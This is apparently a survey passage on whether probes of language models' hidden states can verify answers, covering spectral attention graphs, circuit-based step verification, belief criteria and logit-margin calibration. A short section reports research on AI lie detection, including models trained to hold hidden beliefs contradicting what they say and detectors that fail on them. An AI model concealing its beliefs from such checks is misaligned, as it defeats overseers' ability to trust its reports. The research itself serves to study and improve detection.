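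Much of the detector's accuracy comes from position. When each stream was scored separately on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, direction alone picked the right answer 73.2% of the time, region 64.7% and motion 59.4%. Combining them raised accuracy to 75.1%. Motion was the best single stream on VitaminC, which involves checking a claim against evidence, so it is also informative about correctness. The stronger results for position on science questions count somewhat against the view that position mainly reflects the topic.

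The later paper also makes the original results harder to trust. Its rerun of the displacement reader on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2% on ARC-Challenge, while Damirchi and colleagues report 82.2% for the same model and benchmark. The later paper does not explain the 20-point gap. In the rerun, the displacement reader was on average 2.7 points ahead of the linear probe on Llama, level with it on Qwen2.5-14B and 2.5 points behind it on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The three-stream detector beat both on all three models, so the detector's advantage does not depend on the earlier claim.

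Like the displacement reader, the detector was tested only on supplied answers. For each question it scores several candidates, exactly one of which is right, and picks the one with the highest score. A verifier would need a single answer's score to be a reliable sign that the answer is correct, and no experiment shows whether it is. The candidates are also short options or completions rather than written solutions, so the results give little evidence about whether a chain of reasoning is sound. Damirchi and colleagues leave written reasoning to future work.

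The researchers checked for one shortcut, always choosing the shortest answer. They dropped two well-known benchmarks, TriviaQA and HaluEval, because this rule was right 88.8% and 95.9% of the time. On the benchmarks they kept, it did worse than chance, but that does not fully rule out length as a clue. On ARC-Challenge, the shortest answer was right only 9.8% of the time, when chance is 25%. Unless ties in length explain the low figure, a detector could gain something just by avoiding short answers. The paper does not test a rule that picks the longest answer.

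On the reasoning benchmarks, the detector was about 18 points more accurate than choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest average token probability. On FACTOR, three sets of text completions in which each wrong option changes one fact, the detector was 5 to 14 points less accurate than that method.

### Attention as a graph

A different approach looks at the links between tokens, using the attention maps that Gnosis also reads. Noël (2026), in *Geometry of Reason*, turned each map into a graph, with tokens as its points and attention as the links between them. The strength of a link is the average of the attention in the two directions:

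$$W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_{ij} + A_{ji})$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. Noël averaged the links over all heads in a layer and computed the graph's *Laplacian*, $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each token's total link strength. The eigenvectors of $L$ are patterns over the tokens. In smooth patterns, strongly linked tokens have similar values, while in jagged ones the values jump from one linked token to the next. Any set of hidden states is a mixture of these patterns, much as a sound is a mixture of low and high notes.

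Noël used four main measures:

- The *Fiedler value* is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L$. It is zero if the graph falls into separate pieces and grows as the tokens become better connected.
- The *high-frequency energy ratio* (HFER) is the share of the hidden states' energy, meaning the sum of their squared values, that lies in the more jagged half of the patterns.
- *Spectral entropy* is high when the energy is spread over many patterns and low when a few patterns hold most of it.
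- *Smoothness* is high when strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states. It equals $1 - E/E_{\max}$, where $E = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$, $x_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, and $E_{\max}$ is the largest value that $E$ could take for hidden states of that overall size.

For example, if two linked tokens have hidden states that are the single numbers 3 and 1, the smooth part is the average, $(2, 2)$, and the jagged part is the remainder, $(1, -1)$. These parts have energies 8 and 2, so HFER is 2/10, or 0.2.

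Noël classified proofs by having a model read each one and comparing one measure at one layer with a threshold. Noël did not train a separate network, but used labelled proofs to help choose the measure, layer and threshold. Valid proofs tended to have a lower HFER than invalid ones. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy with the best thresholds was between 85.9% and 95.6%. It was between 82.8% and 85.9% when Noël made these choices using data separate from the test data.

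These figures depend heavily on the labels. The test set contained 454 proofs of competition problems in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models wrote the 300 invalid ones. A method that could only tell human writing from machine writing would have scored 100%.

Noël then relabelled some proofs that Lean had rejected as valid. When the spectral method accepted a rejected proof, Noël inspected it and often concluded that the mathematics was sound and that Lean had failed for a technical reason, such as a time limit or a missing import. The main results count 33 to 51 rejected proofs as valid, depending on which model processed them. But a proof's validity can't depend on the model, and every change favoured the method under test. An audit of 51 relabelled proofs found that about one in seven were incomplete.

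For Llama 3.1 8B, Noël relabelled 39 proofs. Counting these as errors would lower the reported accuracy from 94.1% to about 85.5%. By comparison, always answering "invalid" would be right 66.1% of the time.

Two further experiments addressed writing style. The first compared 16 of the relabelled proofs with 16 wrong ones, all written by language models. Only the Fiedler value separated them clearly. In the second, Noël damaged 40 human-written proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas, and had Llama 3.2 1B read them. The average HFER in the last layer rose from 0.331 to 0.378, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. The difference for the same measure, layer and model in the main experiment was 2.66 standard deviations. So a signal remains when people wrote all the proofs, but it is less than half as large, which suggests that authorship accounts for much of the main result.

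Even the smaller signal might not reflect logic. Deleting a step also shortens the proof, and a wrong lemma can make the text look unusual. A useful control would have been to make harmless edits of the same size and check whether HFER stayed the same.

Noël tested whether proof length explained the result by dividing the proofs into five groups, from fewer than 50 tokens to more than 400. Accuracy was between 91.1% and 97.8% in every group, so length alone probably doesn't explain it. But the paper doesn't give the share of valid proofs in each group, and high accuracy is easy to reach in a group with very few valid proofs. The signal was also weakest in the proofs with the most reasoning. Valid and invalid proofs differed by 6.69 standard deviations when they had a single command, but by only 1.31 when they had seven or more.

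Some of the largest differences appeared in the first layer. On Llama 3.2 1B, the Fiedler value there differed between valid and invalid proofs by 3.02 standard deviations, the largest difference for that model. Attention in the first layer depends only on the tokens in the text and their positions, so a difference there has more to do with the surface of the text than with the model following an argument.

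By definition, smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, because $E$ can't be negative or exceed its maximum. But Noël reports averages as high as 1.012 and as low as −0.144, so the code can't have computed the formula exactly as published.

A more persuasive experiment compared attempts by the same model to prove the same theorem. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 attempts for each theorem, and Noël tested different ways of selecting one. The attempt with the lowest HFER was correct 34.2% of the time, against 29.8% when selecting by the model's output probabilities and 22.4% when selecting at random. Combining HFER with the probabilities raised this to 37.1%, which suggests that HFER provides information the probabilities don't, though Noël does not report how well selecting by length would have worked.

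The method did much worse on ordinary written mathematics. On 227 solutions to MATH problems, it was right 77.1% of the time, barely above the 76.6% it would have scored by always predicting the more common label. On a balanced subset, it was right 68.4% of the time.

### Tracing the computation behind a step

The methods above summarise a model's activity without identifying the parts that produced an answer. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to trace those parts for every step of a written solution. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), came out of Meta in October 2025. It has four stages:

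1. **Replace the feed-forward networks.** The numbers inside a feed-forward network rarely have an obvious meaning on their own. The researchers therefore trained a *transcoder* for each layer, a stand-in that imitates the network's input and output but works with a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero at any one time. People can often interpret these features. One, for example, is active when the model is about to multiply.
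2. **Build an attribution graph.** Starting from the model's output, an algorithm works backwards along the strongest influences. The graph's points are input tokens, active transcoder features and possible output tokens. Its links estimate how strongly one point influenced another.
3. **Summarise the graph.** After cutting the weaker parts, the researchers describe the graph with a fixed list of numbers. These include how many features are active, in which layers, how strongly they influence the output, and how densely the points connect. The list also includes the probability and entropy of the output.
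4. **Classify the step.** A set of decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

The researchers tested CRV on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with arithmetic expressions such as (7*((5+9)+7)), Boolean expressions built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", and grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. For the two artificial tasks, arithmetic and Boolean, a larger language model and a program each checked every step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which both agreed. For GSM8K, the larger model labelled the steps and people reviewed a subset, so CRV's score there partly measures how well it agrees with another model.

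The AUROCs were:

| Task | CRV | Best score from the output | Best probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.544 |
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.536 |
| GSM8K | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.560 |

CRV also beat Chain-of-Embedding, which scores the path of hidden states without training on labels. CRV kept its lead on arithmetic among expressions with the same number of operators, so it was not just separating easy problems from hard ones.

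The comparison with the output has the same weakness as LiLaVe's, because CRV learned from labelled examples and the output scores did not. Two of CRV's inputs also come from the output. The probes here are surprisingly weak compared with the 0.82 that Zhang and colleagues' probes reached on GSM8K, although those judged a reasoning model's intermediate answers rather than single steps. The probes here also averaged the hidden state over each step, which may have blurred the signal.

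To see which parts of the graph mattered, Zhao and colleagues removed one group of numbers at a time on the arithmetic task. Removing the numbers that describe how the points connect lowered AUROC from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing those that describe how active and influential the features are instead lowered it to 0.883. The connections, which are the graph's "structure" in the most literal sense, therefore contributed least. CRV seems to rely more on which kinds of features are active, and how strongly.

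### Rare errors and changing subjects

Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, which makes the errors very hard to find. In 100,000 steps there would be about 200 errors. To catch 190 of them, CRV would also flag 79% of the correct steps, or about 79,000, so roughly one in 400 flagged steps would be wrong. CRV's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds, is just under 1% for Boolean steps, 28.9% for arithmetic and 14.3% for GSM8K. The best figures among the alternatives were lower, at 0.4%, 5.6% and 10.8%.

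The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of only 0.570 on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.458 on Boolean steps, which is worse than guessing. Classifiers transferred better between the two artificial tasks, scoring 0.696 from Boolean to arithmetic and 0.616 in the other direction. A classifier trained on all three tasks scored 0.905 on arithmetic, 0.652 on Boolean steps and 0.706 on GSM8K. One classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each. This is evidence against a single internal structure common to sound reasoning in every subject.

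When the researchers plotted the GSM8K graphs in two dimensions, the wrong steps fell inside the larger cloud of correct ones, while some correct steps occupied an area with no errors. They suggest that the computation behind many errors closely resembles a valid one. If so, CRV might be better at picking out a group of steps that are probably correct than at identifying particular errors.

### Correcting an error by changing one feature

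Because transcoder features often have a readable meaning, researchers can change one and observe the effect. In one example, the model had to evaluate (7*((5+9)+7)). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication step. Zhao and colleagues traced the flag to a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 7 to 14, multiplied 21 by 7 and got the correct answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

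These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the feature affected what the model wrote. But a multiplication feature in the last layer is very close to the output, so turning it off may do little more than stop the model from writing a multiplication at that point. The intervention does not explain why the model chose the wrong operation. A person also had to find the feature and decide what it meant. The researchers present the two cases as a proof of concept. A broader test would apply the same change to many steps, including correct ones, to measure how often it fixes errors and how often it causes them.

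The graphs also describe a modified model. Llama wrote the solutions with its original feed-forward networks, but the researchers built the graphs after replacing those networks with transcoders, which imitate them imperfectly. Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes too much computing to be a practical verifier, since it needs a transcoder for every layer and a new graph for every reasoning step. They intend it for developers who have full access to a model and want to learn why it makes mistakes.

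## The case that hidden states show what a model believes, not what is true

Sceptics accept that hidden states often differ between right and wrong answers. They deny that reading this difference amounts to checking the answer. Pieced together from several papers, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An answer is correct if it agrees with the world or with the specification of the task.
2. A hidden state depends only on the input text and the model's weights.
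3. The world can therefore affect a hidden state only through the model's training and its input.
4. So a hidden state can hold the model's evidence that an answer is correct, but not the correctness itself.
5. When that evidence points firmly to a wrong answer, the hidden states will resemble those of a correct one, and a probe will accept it.

For questions about the world, the first four steps are hard to dispute. Suppose someone asks a model who a country's prime minister is on the day before a change of government, then asks again in the same words the day after. If the model gives the same answer, the text and the weights are identical, so the hidden states are too. Any probe must then give the same score both times, even though the answer was right on the first day and wrong on the second.

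Mathematics is different because the text of a problem determines its right answer. A powerful enough probe of the hidden states could therefore, in principle, always judge an answer correctly, though it might have to solve the problem itself. Sceptics then have to argue that a model processes a wrong rule much as it processes a right one. Zhao and colleagues saw something like this in their plot, where the wrong steps fell within the cluster of correct ones.

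The fifth step is a prediction that experiments can test. It also depends on what "firmly" means, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time while its hidden states still contain signs of a possible error.

### Properties that coincide with truth

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B, a Meta model, using simple statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya." They trained the probes, which are small networks, on several topics and tested them on one left out of training. On scientific facts, accuracy was 81 to 83%, depending on the layer. When they negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. That would happen if the probes gave a negated sentence much the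 same score as the original. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann concede that more varied training data would probably produce better probes, but they worry more about the labels. Researchers can only label statements whose truth people have already settled, and for such statements truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online. A probe that detected one of these properties would do well on the test, but it could fail on claims that are true and unpopular, or that nobody has checked, which is where an internal check would be most useful. Methods that need no labels face a related problem, as Farquhar and colleagues also argued in 2023. The worry about labels applies less to maths probes, because their labels come from reference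 answers that don't depend on popular opinion.

Another objection is that a probe can be accurate without reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's opinions.

A probe can be right where the model is wrong, which makes it hard to use probes to find out what a model believes but is encouraging for anyone who wants to check its answers. If a model's errors follow a pattern that shows in its hidden states, a probe can learn that pattern, even when the model's output is confident.

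### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions that a pattern in a model's hidden states should meet to count as belief-like. Each condition is a matter of degree and can be used to test a correctness probe.

- *Accuracy* means that the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Correctness probes do fairly well here, often with AUROCs above 0.8 on the kind of problem they were trained on.
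- *Coherence* means that the readings are logically consistent and survive rewording. A correctness probe should score "0.5" and "1/2" alike, and it should not give high scores to two incompatible answers. The probes for true and false statements failed this condition on negations.
- *Uniformity* means that the same reading method works across subjects. The GSM8K probe of Zhang and colleagues came close to guessing on logic puzzles, although Gnosis carried over better to the exam questions in MMLU-Pro.
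- *Use* means that the model relies on the pattern when it produces its output. The experiment in which Li and colleagues shifted attention heads is some evidence of this. The reasoning models of Zhang and colleagues point the other way, since they often kept writing after an answer that the probe scored as correct.

A typical correctness probe therefore meets the first condition on familiar material and the other three only in part. Current probes don't fully support even the claim that hidden states show what a model believes. A probe that checks answers does not need to meet the *use* condition, but it does need to be accurate on new subjects.

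A belief could meet all four conditions and still be false. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Harding's requirement that a pattern represents a property only if it could also misrepresent that property. On that view, stronger evidence that a probe reads a belief is also stronger evidence that what it reads can be false.

Early researchers sometimes took a disagreement between a probe and a model's output as a sign that the model was lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used the label "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and they did not claim that the models intended anything. Such cases were rare on two of their three question sets, where the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.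 Most disagreements arose because either the probe or the output was uncertain. Some of the probes' advantage in accuracy came from their training. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, its outputs were more accurate than the probe on two of the three sets.

Detecting lies remains difficult. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested whether eight published probes would flag the falsehoods or follow the character's beliefs. Many failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Two kinds of probe did much worse on these models than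 on models prompted to lie, and Cooney concludes that current detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs."

### Wrong answers that come from memory

A more direct test of the sceptics' prediction needs errors that arise from something the model has learned. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for them among the answers to 12,293 short factual questions. The name Barack Obama often appears near the word Chicago in training text, so a model may answer "Chicago" when asked where he was born. If it has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston, it may name Portland as her birthplace without any such association. (People can slip in the same way: the paper gives "Obama studied in Chicago" as a correct statement, but he worked and taught there.)

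To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied heavily on the name, and *unassociated* otherwise. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

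Existing detectors separated the unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but for associated errors the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69. The researchers also trained the model to refuse questions it would get wrong and answer those it would get right. After training, it refused 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

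An average over all errors can hide this weakness. The AUROC for a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common the kind is. Associated errors made up 16% of the total here. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones would score

$$0.84 \times 0.90 + 0.16 \times 0.60 \approx 0.85$$

which looks respectable. The share of associated errors also grows with the fame of the subject. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, they made up about 29% of errors.

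The way Cheang and colleagues sorted errors makes their result somewhat less surprising. They defined associated errors as those in which the model's internal processing relies strongly on the subject's name, as it does for correct answers. They then found that detectors had trouble telling these errors from correct answers. They acknowledge that the sorting explains part of the similarity in attention, but measurements they didn't use for sorting also showed a similarity. The hidden states of the subject's name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. The study covers only short factual completions, so it doesn't show how often a long solution goes wrong for a similar reason.

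### A score that rises while the answer stays wrong

Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether a belief must also stay stable during a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct, using the last layer's hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens. Tran then tracked the probe's score, without retraining the probe, as the user replied and the model answered again.

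On 81 of 200 questions, the model's first answer was wrong and stayed wrong when the user asked again. The probe's score for these answers rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rise was just as large in the 67 cases where the model repeated its answer word for word and only the conversation had changed. The score also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that on this model the probe's score follows the answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true.

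Persuasion made the probe much worse at ranking answers. On questions it had not been trained on, its AUROC fell from 0.848 for the model's first answers to 0.649 after the user argued for a wrong answer. Asking the model to judge its own answer true or false gave an AUROC of 0.852 before persuasion and 0.862 after.

When Tran refitted the probe without using the test questions, the rise on persistent errors remained on only two of the six models. It was 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B and smaller on Llama-3-8B. Scores fell on two of the other four models. The finding was also exploratory, since neither of the two hypotheses Tran had registered in advance held up.

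A simpler possible explanation is that a probe trained only on first answers gives higher scores to repeated answers in general, but the scores of correct answers are already too close to 1 to rise much. Tran ran no experiment that altered the hidden states, so does not claim that the pattern causes the model to keep its answer. Under either explanation, a score calibrated on first answers can't be trusted later in a conversation without a new test.

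### What a fallible estimate is good for

Supporters can reply that the same argument would count against a thermometer. The height of its column depends only on the instrument and the heat that reaches it, but it is still evidence of a fever if the readings match the temperature closely enough. People can check this by comparing the readings with those of a trusted instrument.

The comparison is fair, but a thermometer touches the patient, whereas a hidden state has no contact with the world beyond the model's training and input. It therefore resembles a weather forecast more than a measurement. Forecasts can be well calibrated, and therefore useful, without guaranteeing rain. The sceptics' argument rules out an internal score that guarantees an answer about the world is correct, but it leaves open a score whose probabilities roughly match how often answers are correct, on cases similar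 to those used to calibrate it.

Confident errors are the hard case for such a score, but the sceptics' prediction about them is too strong. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on questions about company filings that required finding figures in a table and calculating a change or a ratio. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further attempts all agreed with it. On the larger benchmark, FinQA, between 15 and 23% of the confident answers were wrong. Linear probes separated these from the correct confident answers with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best single score based on the model's output reached 0.55 to 0.63. The probes' lead was largest for answers with the wrong sign and those where the model read the right figures but applied the wrong operation.

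Part of this signal has little to do with knowledge. A probe on an untrained copy of one model, with random weights, still reached an AUROC of about 0.63 across all answers by using surface features of the text. A probe that read the hidden state before the model began its answer recovered most of the advantage on confident answers, so much of what the probes detect may be the difficulty of the question rather than an error in the calculation. Moving a probe between the two financial benchmarks lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

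The probes still helped decide which answers a person should review. For Qwen3-8B on FinQA, reviewing the 20% of answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 38% for a trained combination of output scores and 20% for a random selection. Since about 30% of the model's answers were wrong, a reviewer who used the probe to choose 200 of 1,000 answers would find about 135 errors and miss about 166 among the other 800.

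## Whether hidden states reveal more than the visible output

In Wang's test on company filings, reviewing the fifth of answers selected by a probe caught 45% of the errors. Reviewing the fifth selected by a trained combination of output scores caught 38%, so the hidden states added seven percentage points. Many probing papers omit the comparison with output scores, so readers can't tell how much of a probe's success required access to the model's internals.

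The text and the model's weights completely determine the hidden states, so a perfect reader of the text would learn nothing more from them. In practice, hidden states are useful if a simple predictor can extract more from them than an equally simple one can extract from the output. This comparison depends on the quality of both predictors, and a probe of the hidden states can look impressive because the predictor that uses the output is poor.

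### A cut-off in the wrong place

Villuri and colleagues designed their logic experiment to make this comparison with as few confounds as possible. Their 600 arguments, taken from a collection built by Zhou and colleagues, covered 30 logical structures in 20 subject areas. Each argument had a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed from it by a single change of meaning, usually a switch between a positive and a negative statement. The model had to reply with one word, YES or NO, so the length and style of its answer could not reveal whether it was right.

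Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Its logit margin had an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe, so most of what the probe found was already in the model's output scores.

The model failed because every margin was positive. On average, the margins were 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off at zero. For example, if two valid conclusions have margins of 3.4 and 3.1 and two invalid ones have margins of 2.8 and 2.5, both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones, but the model answers YES to all four. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.93 would make all four answers right.

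Villuri and colleagues fitted roughly that cut-off. They tested it, like the probe, on structures left out of the fitting, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked just as well and needed no labelled examples, but required knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, left the order of the margins largely unchanged and raised accuracy to about 82%.

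The comparison between probe and margin is close because the margin is itself a linear reading of a hidden state:

$$m = u \cdot h_L$$

Here $h_L$ is the final hidden state after normalisation, and $u$ is the difference between the output matrix's weights for YES and for NO. A linear probe differs in that it learns its weights from labelled examples and can read an earlier layer. For the smallest model this helped. The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, almost nine points more than the margin with its fitted cut-off. In larger models of the same family, there was little left to gain:

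| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model must choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

At 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage was 0.008 before rounding, with a 95% interval that barely excludes zero. When the 8B model wrote its answer freely, its accuracy was only 84.8%, because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin also avoids that problem and doesn't require access to hidden states.

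A difference of 0.008 is less trivial than it sounds, because the margin's score was already close to the maximum. The margin ranked about 2% of pairs wrongly, and the probe about 1%. A probe trained on other structures was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged, correcting about 52 mistakes. But it also introduced about 30 new ones, so its overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.2% for the model.

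### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers don't distinguish right from wrong, comparing the margin with a probe can help explain why. Villuri and colleagues give three diagnoses:

- **Miscalibrated:** the margin ranks the cases well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place. One fitted number can repair the answers.
- **Concealed:** a probe ranks the cases well, but the margin does not. Changing the cut-off won't help, so a checker needs the hidden states.
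- **Absent:** neither the margin nor the probe ranks the cases well. The hidden states may contain no usable signal, or at least none that a linear probe can read.

"Concealed" does not imply that the model is hiding anything. The 0.6B model already had the bias towards YES before it was trained on human preferences, so that training did not create the bias.

Qwen3-0.6B's trouble with logic came mostly from miscalibration and partly from concealment. To see how common miscalibration was, the researchers varied the question's wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), but the margin's ability to rank the conclusions changed much less.

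The three diagnoses don't cover every failure. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. Reversing the margin's sign would fix that, but moving the cut-off cannot.

The researchers also built a maze task, partly because an invalid conclusion in the logic task may just sound odd. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is right. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves. A probe that saw only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500, no better than chance.

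The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, a result the researchers diagnose as absence. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That gap of 0.118 is larger than the gap on the logic task, and the margin was so close to guessing that applying a cut-off to it could help little. The tiny gap at 8B may therefore be due as much to the logic task having become easy as to large models revealing more in their outputs. All these tests used artificial problems in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

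### When the model writes the answer itself

Most claims about internal checking concern answers that a model writes freely, which give an output-only baseline much more information. Villuri and colleagues asked their models to write the conclusion of an argument instead of judging one, and used two large language models to grade the results. They then compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

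On material left out of training, the visible features predicted the 4B model's correctness better than the hidden-state probe did, with an AUROC of 0.947 versus 0.818 under strict grading and 0.970 versus 0.837 under lenient grading. Adding the hidden states to the visible features did not improve the prediction. The models often went wrong by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so a classifier could detect many errors without evaluating the argument.

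The choice of labels also affected the results. When the researchers graded answers by counting shared keywords, the probe reached 0.856 and the visible features 0.870. A keyword grade partly measures an answer's wording, so anything that encodes the wording, including a hidden state, will predict the grade. This artificial success also carried over to unfamiliar material. Before the model began writing, a baseline of four features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on unfamiliar material.

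Villuri and colleagues point out that these results do not rule out information about correctness in the hidden states. The results come from small models that were rarely right. Only 5.5% of their conclusions passed the judges' strict grading. A stronger model's wrong solutions may be as long and complete as its right ones, in which case length and format would reveal less about correctness. A baseline built on such features might also match part of Gnosis's score, but Ghasemabadi and Niu did not compare Gnosis with one.

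### Facts that a model ranks correctly but rarely writes

The best evidence of a larger gap comes from factual questions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models encode more facts than their outputs express. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$,

$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S \text{ ranks the correct answer higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer}}$$

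$K$ is close to an AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. The researchers compared a linear probe with three scores based on the output: the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the model's probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every output score.

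One of the questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Of six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were correct and four others, such as "BMW", were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the probability of writing each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the "True" probability ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

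Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the reference answer if it had not appeared. An LLM judge labelled the answers by comparing them with the reference, and agreed with human graders more than 99% of the time. The probe had a higher average $K$ than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40% in relative terms (for example, a $K$ of 0.70 rather than 0.50) and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

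For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. In these cases, the probe could recognise a correct answer that someone else supplied, but it is less useful for choosing among the model's own answers, because none of them is correct. The model's usual answer was right 21.2% of the time. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%.

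The probe learned from 2,000 labelled examples, while the output scores had no training on the task, which may have widened the gap. The tests of LiLaVe and CRV had the same difference in training.

The 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found is much larger than the 0.008 that Villuri and colleagues found, partly because the units differ. Expressed as a relative gain, the advantage of Villuri and colleagues' probe is about 9% for the smallest model and 1% for the largest, which still leaves a large difference. A misplaced cut-off can't explain the rest, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores would leave it unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues found what Villuri and colleagues call concealment.

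But the two teams compared their probes with different kinds of output. The logit margin comes from asking the model to judge a conclusion, so its nearest equivalent in *Inside-Out* is the "True" probability, which was the best output score in every case. It was far ahead of the other two output scores on Llama, where the probe's lead was smallest. Some knowledge that looks hidden when a model writes an answer therefore appears in its output when it judges one.

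The tasks also differ. The prompt in the logic test contains everything needed to reach the verdict, while the factual questions require the model to recall obscure facts, which it usually failed to do. The maze results suggest that probes have the largest advantage on problems a model can only partly solve. That would fit both findings, but no experiment has varied difficulty and task separately enough to confirm it.

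### Predicting success before the answer appears

The question alone can be a good predictor of whether a model will answer correctly. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) separated this effect from signs of correctness in the model's own work. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter "looped" model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model read a few facts and rules, then decided whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

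Earlier versions of the work read the hidden states up to the line marked "FINAL ANSWER" and called the result a prediction made before the answer. Kirin checked the text and found that the correct conclusion appeared before that line in 56% of the answers, so the probe might have been recognising an answer already given. The new version reads only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from attempts that have not yet stated an answer.

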